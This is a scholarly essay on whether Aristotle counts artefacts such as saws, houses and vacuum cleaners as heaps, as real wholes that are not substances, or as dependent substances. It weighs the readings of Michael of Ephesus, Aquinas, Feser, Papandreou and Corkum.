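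Having parts that serve a single end does not distinguish organisms from tools either. The blade and the handle of a saw both contribute to sawing. A rudder lying on the beach steers nothing, so it seems to depend on the ship much as a hand depends on the body. Sailors can refit the rudder the next day, but surgeons can now reattach some severed hands too, if they act quickly.

Even things that are not wholes have functions. Aristotle thinks that fire, water, copper and silver each have some characteristic power to act or be acted on, although it is hard to specify. A function therefore helps to distinguish a whole from a heap only when different parts contribute to it in different ways, as they do in both a saw and an animal.

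In *On the Soul*, Aristotle says that an axe has no soul because a soul is the essence of a natural body that has a source of motion and rest in itself, and an axe is not such a body. This difference is real, but it concerns where changes start, so it leaves open whether cutting is the axe's own end or only the end of the person who swings it.

Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle thinks artefacts have ends of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry presents the matter as simple, saying that we give artefacts their functions, whereas natural things have ends that no designer gave them. Papandreou holds that Aristotle ascribes intrinsic ends to artefacts too. She relies on the craft argument of *Physics* II.8, where Aristotle infers that natural products have ends because artificial products do. In her view, the inference works only if what he says about artefacts is literally true,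 not just a teaching aid.

The argument probably does not require so much. The comparison with growth requires only that each step in building is for the sake of the next, and the end that guides those steps could be in the builder's mind. The wooden saw is better evidence for Papandreou's view. Its maker may have fully intended it to cut, but it cannot, so it is not a saw. Whether something is a saw therefore does not depend only on what somebody intends. Still, a thing's ability to cut may be a fact about the thing even if cutting counts as its *purpose* only because people want things cut. Aristotle's example of the helmsman who tells the carpenter what form a rudder should have raises the question of whose wants matter.

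### The aim and the beneficiary

Aristotle says several times that "for the sake of which" has two senses. He sometimes marks them by putting the Greek pronoun in different cases, roughly "that *of* which" and "that *for* which". Most commentators take the first as the aim of a thing or activity and the second as its beneficiary. For example, the aim of medicine is health, and its beneficiary is the patient.

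On this interpretation, the aim of an eye is seeing and its beneficiary is the animal, while the aim of a saw is sawing and its beneficiary is the carpenter. An organ therefore resembles a tool, because each serves something other than itself. A whole animal differs from a saw because its parts serve the animal itself. A horse's legs, lungs and stomach all work to keep that same horse alive, whereas sawing blunts the saw and does not benefit it.

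We might therefore say that an organism, unlike a tool, benefits from its own parts. This distinction is promising but has some limits. In *Physics* II.2, Aristotle says that we use everything as if it were there for our sake, and that we too are in a sense an end. A farmer benefits from an olive tree just as a carpenter benefits from a saw. The tree differs from the saw because its roots would nourish it even if nobody picked the olives.

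A living thing's end may also include more than its own good. According to *On the Soul* II.4, its most natural function is to produce another like itself. It cannot live for ever, but its kind can continue, and so it shares in the everlasting as far as it is able. In *Aristotle on Teleology*, Monte Johnson (2008) discusses whether Aristotle's natural ends concern the good of individual organisms or whether god or man is the ultimate end of everything. If plants existed ultimately for people, artefacts would not be the only things with an outside beneficiary.

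The test of whether a thing is its own beneficiary also divides things differently from *Physics* II.1, where an inner source of change separates all natural things from artefacts. Fire has such a source, but it is hard to see how rising does the fire any good. At most, the test separates living things from everything else.

Jessica Gelber, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, rejects the usual interpretation of the two senses. She agrees that one of them concerns the aim that a thing acts to achieve. The other, she argues, is the relation between an instrument and its *user*, not its beneficiary. This fits Aristotle's habit of describing the body as an instrument of the soul. But a person can use a tool without benefiting from it, or benefit from a tool that someone else uses. So if Gelber is right, neither Aristotle's distinction nor his comparison with tools directly shows whose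 good a thing serves. There would still be a contrast between the saw, whose user is a separate person, and the living body, whose user is the soul that makes it alive.

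## The view that artefacts are aggregates with a lent purpose

Some readers of Aristotle think a saw is only steel and wood that somebody has arranged for cutting, which makes it much closer to a heap than to a natural whole such as a horse. On this view, the steel and the wood are real things with natures of their own, but the saw is not a further thing, and cutting is its purpose only because people want things cut.

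These readers can appeal to *Metaphysics* VIII.3 (1043b19–23), where Aristotle asks whether the substance of a perishable thing, meaning its form, can exist apart from the thing. He says that in some cases, such as a house or a utensil, it clearly cannot. He adds that perhaps these things, and any others that nature has not put together, are not substances at all, since one might say that a thing's nature is the only substance in perishable things.

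The "perhaps" is important because, as Papandreou (2022) points out in *A Byzantine Metaphysics of Artefacts*, Books VII and VIII contain no argument that concludes that artefacts are not substances and explains why. In VII.7 and VII.8, Aristotle says that animals and plants are substances "most of all", which suggests only that artefacts are not the best examples of substances.

The case for the aggregate reading therefore rests mainly on four claims about artefacts themselves: the parts keep their own natures, nothing in the parts tends towards the whole, the powers of the whole reduce to the powers of the parts plus what people intend to do with them, and the purpose comes from people.

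### A vacuum cleaner

A simple vacuum cleaner makes these claims easier to test. It has a motor with a fan, a hose, a paper bag and a plastic casing. The motor turns the fan, which blows air out of the casing and lowers the pressure inside. Air from the room then flows in through the hose and carries dust with it. The bag lets the air through but traps most of the dust, and the casing stops air from leaking in anywhere else.

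The parts of a vacuum cleaner do not need to be in one to behave as they do. The motor would also turn on a workbench, the hose would carry water and the bag would hold flour. The motor is itself an artefact, and the same is true of its parts. Its wire conducts electricity because it is copper, not because it is in a motor. If we look for natures in Aristotle's sense, we find them in the materials.

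The parts of a vacuum cleaner make up one device because factory workers fastened them together according to a design. If we undo the screws, we no longer have a vacuum cleaner, but we still have everything it was made of. The owner wants the clean floor, while neither the motor nor the machine as a whole wants anything.

### The parts stay what they were

Michael of Ephesus, a Byzantine scholar who wrote a commentary on the *Metaphysics* around 1100, argued that making an artefact does not turn its materials into anything else. When water becomes air, the water is gone, but the stone is still stone after a sculptor finishes a statue. According to Michael, we say that a statue is "of stone", and do not call it "stone", because the stone never became a statue. In the same way, the stones that a builder combines remain stones.

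According to Papandreou, Michael concludes that artefacts have no form. On his view, a house is stones arranged in a certain way, just as pale Socrates is Socrates with a certain colour. The builder adds no new thing to the world. The form of the house exists only in the builder's thought, and only while he is thinking of it.

Michael also argues from the threshold, which Aristotle distinguished from a lintel by its position alone. If we lift the beam out, the threshold ceases to exist, although the wood is unchanged. Michael thinks the form of a substance could not disappear so easily, and he extends the conclusion to every artefact. But the threshold is an unusually favourable example, because we can carry a box or a vacuum cleaner into another room without destroying it.

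More importantly, Michael says that the form of the box is a certain shape, while its end is to keep goods in. If he is right that the two differ, the end has to come from somewhere other than the form. However, this sharp division is hard to reconcile with Aristotle's suggestion in VII.17 that the essence of a house or a bed is perhaps its end.

Papandreou thinks Michael departs from Aristotle, who holds that a sculptor making a statue brings a new thing into existence. Michael was following Alexander of Aphrodisias, a much earlier commentator on Aristotle, who held that the forms of natural things are substances but the forms of artefacts are only qualities.

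In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas argued differently, holding that whatever is added to something already complete is only an accident of it, meaning a feature that is not part of what the thing is. A man is already a man before he turns pale, and wood is already wood before a carpenter makes it into a table. The shape of the table is therefore an accident of the wood.

Marmodoro and Page (2016), in *Aquinas on Forms, Substances and Artifacts*, quote Aquinas applying this to a house. The form of a house does not make its parts what they are, so the house is only "a unity by aggregation". Similarly, a craftsman chooses iron for a saw because iron is hard, and the form of the saw does not make it hard. The soul of an animal, by contrast, makes every part of the body the kind of thing it is.

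Marmodoro and Page describe the form of a living thing as "descending" into its matter. When a cat eats a mouse, for example, its body turns the mouse into the flesh, blood and bone of a cat. A vacuum cleaner does not turn the dust it takes in into anything else, and it did not make its own copper or paper. Rooney (2023) defends the general principle Aquinas relies on, that things must change in kind whenever they come to compose something new. By that principle, the motor and hose would not compose something new, because they stay the same kind of thing when they are assembled.

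The plastic casing is more of a problem. Manufacturers usually make plastic from oil, and the oil does not remain oil. The philosopher Eleonore Stump raises a similar difficulty about styrofoam, which people designed but seems more like water than like an axe. Aquinas says that craft can produce things with substantial forms, such as frogs and snakes, if it uses natural powers. Michael Rota infers that, for Aquinas, some artefacts are substances.

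A defender of the aggregate reading can accept that plastic is a new kind of material and still deny that a casing is a new kind of thing, because a factory could have moulded the same plastic into a bucket. This reply seems right, but it limits the argument to things people make by shaping and assembling materials, which are only some of the things people produce.

### What holds the parts together

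Joe Sachs thinks artefacts owe even their unity to natural things. In his article on the *Metaphysics* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes that they borrow both their material and their "very holding-together" from nature. This is what he means when he says that everything except living things has only "borrowed being". The screws in a vacuum cleaner hold because steel is rigid and plastic grips it, and neither material does this for the sake of the machine.

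Sachs's example is a wagon. The maker must have the whole wagon in mind while fitting each joint, but only nails and glue hold the finished wagon together. It starts to fall apart as soon as it is made, and faster with use. An animal also wears out, but it continually replaces its material and keeps its form without any craftsman.

In *Substance, teleology, and intentionality*, Edward Feser (2023) describes a hammock that Tarzan makes by tying living liana vines together. The vines naturally take root, draw up water and grow towards the top of the forest. None of this helps to keep them in the shape of a hammock, so Tarzan has to keep pruning them and retying any that come loose. The example is a good one because the parts are alive and have ends of their own, which do not include forming a hammock.

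Unlike a vine, the hose of a vacuum cleaner is made to fit the machine, so it seems to be *for* the vacuum cleaner, much as a hand is for the body. Aryeh Kosman's comparison of a dog with a house, discussed in Papandreou's *The Relation Between Parts and Whole in Artefacts* (2023), suggests how the two cases differ. Bricks are for building, but the clay in them is less closely connected with the house, since nothing about clay makes it material for a house. In a dog, the connection with the whole continues through the legs to the flesh and bone, and even to the elements in them.

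So the materials of an artefact do not tend towards the whole, but this is less obviously true of its components. Supporters of the aggregate reading can say that the hose is for the machine only because its designer intended it to be. That may be correct, but it relies on the separate claim that the purposes of artefacts come from people.

A thing can also need outside help to stay together and still be one thing. In *Metaphysics* X.1, Aristotle ranks things held together by nails or glue below natural wholes, but he still discusses them as things that are one. Sachs, who does not call artefacts heaps either, says that a table or a chair is a "this", something definite that we can point to, although only a living thing makes itself a "this" by its own activity.

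### Whether the whole has powers of its own

Feser holds that a substance has powers irreducible to those of its parts, and that an artefact has no such powers. Tarzan's vine hammock supports a sleeper because the vines are strong and tied in a certain way, and it counts as a hammock because he intends to sleep in it. Likewise, an engineer could calculate how strongly a vacuum cleaner sucks from the speed of the fan, the width of the hose and how easily air passes through the bag, without mentioning cleaning.

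Yet no part of a vacuum cleaner can clean a carpet by itself. On a workbench, the motor and fan only stir the air, and the hose does nothing. Stump defines an emergent whole as one with properties and powers that are not simply the sum of those its constituents have when taken one by one, outside their arrangement. By this definition, a vacuum cleaner seems to be an emergent whole, although Stump thinks that Aquinas's substances are emergent wholes and that artefacts are mere sums of their parts.

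Marmodoro and Page make this objection with computers, compasses and astrolabes (instruments for observing the stars). All of them can do things that their parts cannot do separately, so they would count as substances under Stump's test, but Aquinas denies that artefacts are substances.

The obvious solution is to say that the powers of an artefact reduce to those of its parts *as arranged*. This is much more plausible, but it makes the contrast with living things harder to defend. Biologists explain much of what a vine does by describing how its cells are arranged and how they affect one another. Feser denies that such an explanation could be complete, but anyone who thinks it could be will find no difference here between the vine and the hammock. Of the four claims, this one supports the aggregate reading least.

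### A purpose on loan

The claim about purpose is more persuasive. Suppose everyone stopped caring about dust. A vacuum cleaner, if switched on, would still draw in the same dust at the same rate, but there would be no reason to call this success or to call a blocked hose a fault. If a change in what people want can remove the purpose without changing the machine, the purpose does not seem to have been in the machine.

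A tree is different in this respect. If people lost all interest in trees, a tree with diseased roots would still be doing badly.

Feser compares the purpose of an artefact with the meaning of a sentence, using the philosopher John Searle's distinction between different ways in which something can be *about* something else. A thought about the Eiffel Tower is about the tower in its own right. A written sentence about the tower is only marks on paper, and gets its meaning from people who use such marks to express their thoughts. Dark clouds do not really mean anything, though we say that they "mean" rain. For Feser, a living thing has its purpose in its own right, as a thought has its meaning, while an artefact gets its purpose from people, as a sentence does its meaning. An aggregate, like the clouds, can only seem to have a purpose.

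He illustrates this with the hammock after Tarzan forgets about it. The vines die, come untied and drop to the ground in a tangle, which is no longer a hammock, only an aggregate of dead fibres. The pile might stop water from running between the trees, as a dam would, but it is not a dam, because nobody built it for that purpose.

In this story, the vines lose their arrangement and Tarzan also stops intending to use them. A working vacuum cleaner that nobody wants keeps its arrangement, but nobody intends to use it. It is unclear what Feser should say about this case. The vacuum cleaner is still an artefact with a purpose if the manufacturer's intention is enough, but if someone must intend to use it now, it could become an aggregate while standing untouched in a cupboard. Defenders of the aggregate reading have to decide whether makers or users lend the purpose.

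In a discussion below Feser's essay, one reader imagined two almost identical rocks, one hammered into shape by a hunter and the other shaped by natural forces, and asked how they could differ in kind if the hunter throws both at rabbits. The reply was that they do not differ, because using either rock imposes a purpose on it and so makes it an artefact. This is consistent, but it stretches "artefact" far beyond Aristotle's products of craft, since nobody made the second rock.

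One might object that the unwanted vacuum cleaner can still clean floors, which a pile of sand never could. Aristotle takes such abilities seriously, since he holds that a wooden saw is a saw in name only because it cannot cut. Supporters of the aggregate reading can reply that the pile of vines can also hold back water, and that almost anything could be useful to somebody, so having an ability is not enough for having a purpose. That is a good answer about purpose, but it does not show that a vacuum cleaner is no more unified than the pile.

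### From "not a substance" to "heap"

Even without its "perhaps", the remark in VIII.3 would mean only that artefacts are not substances. Something can fail to be a substance without being a heap. A syllable, for example, is more than its letters but is not a natural substance.

Corkum (2023), in *Aristotle on Artifactual Substances*, reports that the standard interpretation denies that artefacts are substances, but that its supporters disagree about why. Some say that artefacts lack autonomy, some that they are impermanent, and some that they are only accidental unities. None of these reasons implies that artefacts are heaps. A thing can depend on others, or perish, and still be one thing, and pale Socrates is an accidental unity but not a heap. Papandreou holds that artefacts are neither substances nor heaps, because they have a form of their own.

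To conclude that an artefact is a heap, and not merely that it isn't a substance, defenders of the aggregate reading must also show that nothing in the artefact itself makes its parts one. Michael comes closest, because he denies any form in the object. Aquinas thinks that a house does have a form, though an accidental one, and Marmodoro and Page find in his work a range of cases between a cat and a basket of oranges.

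Feser distinguishes artefacts from aggregates because an artefact has an imposed purpose and an aggregate has none. One could reply that this difference lies entirely in Tarzan's mind, so the vines in his hammock are no more unified than the pile they later become. But Feser also says that the purpose determines how Tarzan has to tie and prune the vines. The knots are where they are because the hammock has to bear a man's weight, whereas the tangle on the ground has no such explanation. Anyone who calls the hammock a heap has to argue that this explains only how the vines came to be tied, not what the hammock now is.

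## The view that artefacts are real wholes but not substances

If the order of the knots is part of what a hammock is, and not just a record of how Tarzan tied it, then the hammock has a form and is not a heap, but it might still not be a substance. In the *Introduction* to her book *Aristotle's Ontology of Artefacts*, Papandreou (2023) reports that scholars disagree about both whether artefacts are substances and why they rank below living things. Only one earlier book, Katayama's (1999), deals with the subject at length.

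She holds that a house is a real whole, because it has a form, but not a substance, because its bricks remain complete things inside it. She therefore opposes Christopher Shields, who thinks Aristotle's artefacts are only heaps of matter. She also opposes Kosman and Morel, who treat the form of an artefact as an accidental attribute of its materials.

### Why a house is not a heap

In *Physics* I.7, Aristotle distinguishes things that come to be "without qualification" from things that only come to be something or other, as when Socrates, who already exists, learns music. His examples of coming to be without qualification include plants and animals, but also a statue, which comes from a change of shape, a figure of Hermes, which a sculptor carves out of stone, and a house, which did not exist before a builder put it together. In *Physics* VII.3 he says it would be absurd to describe a man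 or a house that has just come into existence as having been altered.

Papandreou (2023), in *Artefacts as Hylomorphic Compounds*, takes this as her main evidence that artefacts have forms of their own. If a house were just bricks with a new attribute, building it would only alter the bricks, not bring a new thing into existence. She rejects the objection that Aristotle uses artefacts here merely because they are easy to picture, since he would hardly explain coming into existence with examples that were not cases of it.

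Carving a Hermes is harder to distinguish from teaching Socrates music, since in both cases something that already exists takes on a new feature. Papandreou answers that the material itself must change in the way the form requires. A rock placed on a stack of papers is still only a rock, and a cucumber eaten in the morning is still only a cucumber, even if we call it breakfast. She says much the same about a beam that becomes a threshold when a builder lays it under a door. This deprives Michael of Ephesus of his best example, because he argued from the threshold to artefacts in general, and on her account a threshold is not strictly an artefact.

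But learning music seems to change Socrates internally too. Papandreou admits this and replies that no new object results. This fairly describes how Aristotle sorts the cases, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that a statue is a new object.

Papandreou next argues from the way we name artefacts. Michael inferred from the phrase "of stone" that the stone never became a statue, but she draws nearly the opposite conclusion. When Socrates turns pale, "Socrates" remains the noun and "pale" is the adjective. If a statue were just bronze with a certain shape, we would expect "bronze" to remain the noun too. Instead, "statue" is the noun and "bronze" becomes the adjective. In *Metaphysics* VII.7, Aristotle also applies this rule to a house, calling it "bricken" and not "bricks". He adds that, strictly speaking, a thing comes to be from a material that changes, not from one that remains.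 This makes it difficult to use the rule, as Michael did, to show that nothing new has come about.

Michael also held that the form of a house exists only in the builder's thought. Aristotle does say that a house comes from the house in the builder's mind, much as a human being comes from a human being. But in XII.9 he says that knowledge in the productive crafts is the essence of the product without its matter. Papandreou infers that the form the builder thinks of is the form of the house, and that this same form exists with matter in the finished building. This argument is limited, because Aristotle also says that health comes from the form of health in the doctor's mind, and health is a condition of the patient, not a further thing. She answers that only a new thing has to come from something of the same kind that already exists in actuality. That may be right, but we must already know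 that a house is a new thing to apply it, so this argument depends on the one from *Physics* I.7.

In the passages where Aristotle doubts that artefacts are substances, he does not doubt that they have forms. In VII.17, he explains why these bricks are a house by pointing to an essence in them. In VIII.3, he denies that the form of a house can exist apart from it, just before doubting that houses are substances. As Papandreou observes, this suggests that a house does have a form, though not a separate, Platonic one.

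She also uses a stack of paper to make the same point as Aristotle's shoe example. In *Physics* IV.5, Aristotle describes the parts of a heap as separate but touching, which is true of the loose sheets in a stack. If we spread glue over every sheet and press them together, we get a continuous block that nobody can read. If we instead glue the sheets along one edge in the right order, we get something that is also continuous but, unlike the block, has the form of a book.

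### A house and a horse

An empty house is still a house, just as a sleeping horse is still a horse, because each keeps the ability that its kind requires. Papandreou (2023), in *The Relation between Matter and Form in Artefacts*, points out that a house has to be able to give shelter when somebody uses it, whereas a horse has to be able to eat, grow and move by itself. The horse's soul is the source of these activities, but the form of the house is not the source of any activity. In a note, Papandreou calls the form in an artefact "inert".

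She does not think this is the immediate reason why a house is not a substance. Fire has its own source of movement, but Aristotle denies in VII.16 that it is a substance.

The materials of a house are also less closely tied to its form than an animal's are. The same wood can become a chest or a bed, and Aristotle adds in VIII.4 that the same product can come from different materials, such as a couch made of wood or stone. In his biology, by contrast, a human embryo develops from the mother's menstrual fluid once the father's seed has acted on it. That fluid can become only a human being, and a human being cannot develop from anything else.

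*Metaphysics* IX.7 helps to explain the difference. Bricks are potentially a house once nothing more has to be added, removed or changed, but they need a builder to become one. The material of an animal develops into an animal through its own source of change, as long as nothing prevents it. Kosman and Montgomery Furth base their accounts of unity on this contrast. Papandreou accepts the contrast but questions which of Aristotle's requirements for a substance an artefact would fail because its matter and form are loosely tied. The contrast shows that a house is less unified than a horse, but it does not by itself show that a house is not a substance.

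She finds the requirement in the rule of VII.13 that no substance contains other substances in actuality. For her, a part is actual if it is what it is independently of the whole. A brick in a wall is a brick because it is baked clay of a certain shape and hardness, just as it was on the pallet. It is more like a musician in an orchestra than like half of an undivided line, which exists only potentially. A horse's eye, by contrast, is an eye because of what it does in the horse. So the house contains thousands of things that are already complete, while the horse contains none.

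A house is more unified than an orchestra, because the builder has joined the bricks together, while the musicians do not touch. Papandreou therefore ranks living things as the most unified, then artefacts, then things like orchestras, and heaps last.

Aristotle never says outright that the parts of artefacts are actual. The best evidence is a sentence in V.26 (1023b32–36), where he says that something continuous and limited is a whole when it is one thing made up of several parts, especially if the parts are present only potentially, but even if they are present actually. He then compares natural wholes with products of craft. Papandreou matches the two comparisons, so that natural wholes have potential parts and artefacts have actual ones.

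Christopher Kirwan had already read the passage similarly. He suggested that an island that was never divided is more of a whole than one the sea once cut in two, and that artefacts are lesser wholes because their parts were once separate. The two comparisons need not match, since Aristotle could be grading wholes on two different scales. But VII.16 supports Papandreou. Aristotle says there that the parts are potential when they are one and continuous *by nature* and not by force, and he thinks nails and glue hold things together by force.

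A further difficulty is that the rule in VII.13 mentions *substances*, and, as Corkum objects, bricks are not obviously substances. Papandreou replies that Aristotle uses the word because he is arguing against followers of Plato, who regarded universals as substances. On Papandreou's reading, Aristotle speaks only of "parts" by VII.16, so what matters is that the bricks are actual, each with its own matter and form. This reading is possible, but it makes the rule stricter than its wording, and the argument that a house is not a substance depends on the stricter version.

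### How substance can be all or nothing when unity is not

Papandreou holds that unity comes in degrees but that a thing either is or is not a substance. These claims can seem to conflict, because she also says that artefacts fail to be substances *because* they are less unified. They can both be true if being a substance requires a certain degree of unity, as passing an exam requires a certain mark. A house can then be much more unified than an orchestra and still, like the orchestra, not be unified enough to be a substance.

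However, the standard for being a substance has to be very high. On her ranking, the parts of different wholes are independent to different degrees. She notes that a window seems to depend on the house more than a brick does. The hose of a vacuum cleaner may depend on the machine even more. If the parts of a substance could have a fairly low degree of independence, some artefacts might count as substances. She avoids this by requiring the whole to take over the identity of its parts completely, which makes her two claims consistent. But then even a small amount of independence in the parts of an animal would prevent it from being a substance.

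It is less certain that Aristotle himself thought of substance as all or nothing. His remark in VII.7 and VII.8 that animals and plants are substances "most of all" suggests that substance comes in degrees. Papandreou replies that Aristotle is arguing there against Plato's separate Forms, and does not mean that artefacts lack forms. That is a good answer to Michael, who denied that artefacts have forms, but it does not explain why Aristotle would write "most of all" if nothing could be a substance to a lesser degree.

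Her view also has the odd consequence that a house has what she calls a "substantial form" without being a substance. In its defence, she argues that being a compound of matter and form is not the same as being a substance. A heart is more than flesh in a certain arrangement, yet Aristotle excludes the parts of animals from the substances in VII.16. And the unmoved movers, the eternal beings that he thinks ultimately cause the motion of the heavens, are substances with no matter at all. A house may be like the heart, a compound of matter and form that is not a substance. The parallel is imperfect, though, because a heart is part of an animal, which is a substance, whereas a house is not part of any larger whole.

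### Why the bricks stay bricks

The form of a house does not transform the bricks in the way an animal's body transforms its food. According to Papandreou, this is because the form is in the house as a whole but outside the materials. Mortar, for example, lies between the bricks and holds them together without changing what any of them is.

She relies partly on *Metaphysics* V.4, where Aristotle distinguishes things that grow together from things that merely touch. When things grow together, a single thing present in both parts makes them grow as one. In a horse, this is its nature, which is present in the legs as much as in the eyes. The horse heals its own wounds and carries on its own life. A house has nothing like this. If a brick cracks, the other bricks do not repair it, and somebody who lives there has to replace it. The house also shelters nothing until somebody lives in it or keeps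 belongings in it.

Papandreou therefore argues that an artefact's parts remain actual because the artefact depends on someone else, usually its user, for both its upkeep and its activity. She does not conclude that an empty house exists only potentially, since its form still orders the bricks when nobody is at home.

The way artefacts perish seems to fit this account. In a short work on length of life, Aristotle says that a house perishes differently from a natural thing, but he does not explain how. Papandreou conjectures that an artefact never dies a natural death. An animal ages from within, whereas rust destroys a knife only by destroying the iron. A gale that tears a house apart destroys it *as* a house, because it undoes the arrangement that made the bricks one thing.

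The user may matter less to this explanation than she suggests. A stone bridge can stand for centuries without repairs, and its stones become no more or less actual when people stop crossing it. They remain distinct because nothing in the bridge transforms them. Users supply what the bridge lacks, but the lack alone is enough to explain why its parts stay as they were.

### Transplanted hearts

Papandreou writes that an eye separated from the body stops being an eye and can never become one again, whereas a stone from a demolished house is still a stone and can go into another building. This was a natural contrast for Aristotle to draw, but surgeons now transplant corneas, kidneys and hearts, and biologists keep human cells alive and dividing in dishes. Some parts of animals therefore seem able to exist apart from the animal they came from. If they were actual parts all along, then by the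 rule in VII.13 animals are not substances either.

Papandreou has a good reply about the cells. Cutting a line in half gives us two actual lines, but does not show that there were already two lines before the cut. She says we should ask what the whole is like while it is undivided, not what a part is like after we remove it. A skin cell may therefore be a thing in its own right in the dish without having been one in the skin.

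A donated heart is a harder case, because it was already a heart before it entered the recipient's body, as a brick was already a brick before it entered the wall. Papandreou could answer that being a heart involves pumping blood for *some* animal, whereas being a stone does not involve belonging to any building. She does say that a hand never had an identity apart from being part of a whole. On this reply, a heart depends on being part of an animal, but not of any particular one.

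The reply preserves the difference between a heart and a stone, but it works less well for parts made for a particular kind of machine. A rudder is for some ship or other, much as a heart is for some animal or other, and both can be moved from one to another. To maintain the contrast, she would have to say that a rudder is just shaped wood, whereas a heart is not just muscle, because living muscle also depends on the animal. She would then be relying on the close tie between matter and form in living things, which she had hoped to avoid using to explain why artefacts are not substances.

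### Welded bars and cast bronze

Some artefacts seem to have no actual parts. If a smith welds two iron bars end to end and files the joint smooth, there may be no boundary left between them. A bronze statue cast in a single pour never had separate pieces.

The welded bar is the easier case for Papandreou. In VII.16, Aristotle restricts potential parts to things that are one by nature, and excludes things joined by force or by growing together, which he calls a deformity. Asclepius, an ancient commentator, suggested that Aristotle was thinking of adjacent fingers that have grown together. A weld joins the bars by force, so Papandreou can say that they remain actual parts even when we can no longer see where they meet.

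She discusses the bronze statue and gives two answers. One is that the bronze is actual because it is bronze, whether or not it is the material of a statue. The other is that even a change of shape brings many parts together into one thing. In the *Categories*, Aristotle says that "rough" and "smooth" do not really name qualities but describe how a thing's parts lie in relation to one another, so a sculptor who smooths a lump of bronze is rearranging its parts.

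The first answer is true, but it concerns the statue's material, not its parts. It shows that bronze does not need to be a statue, which is again the loose tie between matter and form. The second answer does give the statue parts, but it does not show that they are actual. The left and right halves of a solid bronze figure are much like the two halves of an undivided line, so they seem to be only potential parts.

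She also cannot easily say that the bronze, like the iron in the weld, is one only by force, since molten bronze runs together and sets without nails or glue. She could say that the bronze, not the statue, is one by nature. But then the statue would get its unity from its material, which is close to what Antiphon thought about the bed.

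## The view that artefacts are dependent substances

A bronze statue cast in a single pour seems to have no actual parts, so Papandreou's argument does not clearly rule it out as a substance. Corkum thinks that artefacts assembled from many parts are substances too. On his reading of Aristotle, they depend on natural substances such as human beings, which lowers their rank but does not stop them from being substances.

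### What a house shares with a horse

Corkum starts from the *Categories*, a short work in which Aristotle describes the typical features of substances. We can describe a particular horse as brown, but we cannot predicate that horse of anything else, and the same is true of a particular house. Neither has an opposite, as hot has cold. Neither comes in degrees, since one house can be better than another but not more of a house. Most distinctively, a substance can take on opposite qualities while remaining the same thing, as a house does when it is cold in January and warm in July.

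In the *Metaphysics*, the tests are stricter, and a substance must be a "this", unified and separate. Corkum argues that artefacts seem at first to pass these tests too. We can point to a house, its parts belong together because of its characteristic activity, and it seems as able as a horse to exist on its own.

The tests in the *Categories* are easy to pass. Even a pile of sand has no opposite and can be wet in the morning and dry by noon. So these tests may show that a house is not a quality, but Corkum needs the test of unity to show that it is more than a heap.

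### Substances that rest on other substances

Corkum explains the lower rank of artefacts with the modern idea of grounding. One fact grounds another if the second holds in virtue of the first. For example, physical facts might ground chemical facts, which might in turn ground biological facts. Chemistry would then be fundamental relative to biology, but not fundamental without qualification.

The redness of a red wooden chair exists only because something is red, and if that something is the chair, the chair grounds its colour. But the chair itself is fundamental only in a qualified sense. It exists partly in virtue of its natural material, the wood, since a chair is a seat, legs and a back arranged in a certain way. It also exists partly in virtue of human nature, since it is for sitting, and sitting depends on how human legs bend.

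The carpenter is a human being, so she is a natural substance and more fundamental than the chair. She also caused the chair to exist. But a definition of a chair by its arrangement or purpose need not mention her, and the chair is partly grounded in what it is to be human, not in the fact that this particular person made it.

Being comfortable is a better example than colour for Corkum's purposes, because the planks were not comfortable before the carpenter made them into a chair. The wood of a red chair is also red, so Antiphon could say that the redness belongs to the wood rather than the chair.

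Corkum finds a precedent in Aristotle's view of mathematics. He reads Aristotle as holding that some mathematical objects are properties of perceptible things, but that mathematicians treat them as substances when doing mathematics. In general, Corkum counts something as a substance if, within some domain, we cannot predicate it of anything else. It is a substance "most of all" if this remains true when the domain includes everything.

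Corkum uses the same idea to reconcile Aristotle's *Categories*, where an individual horse is a primary substance, with his *Metaphysics*, where the substance of the horse is its form. He suggests that the *Categories* gives a snapshot of the world, in which the horse is as fundamental as anything. The *Metaphysics* adds form and matter to explain how things change, and the horse is then only relatively fundamental.

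This complicates the contrast with artefacts, because the individual horse depends on something else too. The difference between them must be in their forms. Corkum therefore says that artefacts are not absolutely fundamental because natural forms ground the forms of artefacts.

### The usual reasons for exclusion

Mary Louise Gill argues that artefacts are not substances because they are not autonomous. They need people to make, maintain and use them. Corkum replies that a substance can need something else in order to exist. Human beings are substances, yet he could not have existed without his parents, and sick people may not survive without a doctor.

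He also questions how different making is from natural generation. Aristotle sometimes treats the form in the craftsman's mind as what produces the artefact. The craftsman might then only enable the form to do so, as sunlight and water enable an acorn to grow into an oak.

The comparison with parents works well for the point about origins but is less convincing about upkeep, because a house cannot repair itself as a sick animal's body often does. Corkum accepts that a lack of autonomy may be what makes something an artefact, but denies that it is what keeps an artefact from being a full substance.

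Aryeh Kosman holds that an artefact is only an accidental unity, like a white horse. One might support this by saying that a chair's legs, seat and back were already substances before the carpenter joined them, and that no substance contains other substances in actuality, according to the rule in *Metaphysics* VII.13. Corkum doubts that Aristotle accepts this rule, because it leads directly to the puzzle about definition that ends the chapter.

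Although Aristotle raises a difficulty for the rule, he still says at the end of VII.16 that clearly no substance consists of substances. Corkum cannot easily reply that the legs of a chair are not substances, because they are artefacts and he thinks artefacts are substances. His best option is probably to say that the rule applies only to things that are substances "most of all". This would be consistent with the rest of his view, but Aristotle states no such restriction.

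Corkum accepts that artefacts usually have the features his opponents mention. He thinks these features follow from what things like chairs are, which is arrangements that somebody imposes on natural materials for human use. Wood does not arrange itself into a chair, so somebody usually has to make the chair and repair it. Because the arrangement is foreign to the wood, the chair's unity is accidental, and the chair is likely to fall apart eventually.

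This is a good explanation, but if a chair's unity is only accidental, the chair passes the test of unity less easily than it first seemed to.

### How Corkum reads the difficult passages

In VIII.3 Aristotle says that houses and utensils are "perhaps" not substances, so Corkum can read him as denying only that they are substances without qualification. Corkum also infers that we call some things substances to a lesser degree, because VII.7 says that animals and plants are substances "most of all". He acknowledges that the Greek adverb translated "most of all" could instead mean "certainly", and that strictly it describes how we *call* things substances.

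Corkum also discusses a passage in Book XI (1060b23–28), where Aristotle says that the form of a house clearly does not exist in separation. Many scholars take "separate" to mean "able to exist independently", but Corkum takes it to mean something closer to "not grounded in anything else". On his interpretation, the passage explains that a house ranks below a horse because of its form, not because it needs builders.

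The end of VII.17 is harder for Corkum to explain, because there Aristotle restricts substance to what has come together in accordance with nature, without a "perhaps". Corkum could again take "substances" to mean substances most of all, as he does when Aristotle says in VIII.2 that a threshold or a box is only analogous to substance. Each of these readings is possible, but if we add the qualification whenever Aristotle seems to exclude artefacts, it is hard to see what Aristotle could have written that would count against Corkum's view.

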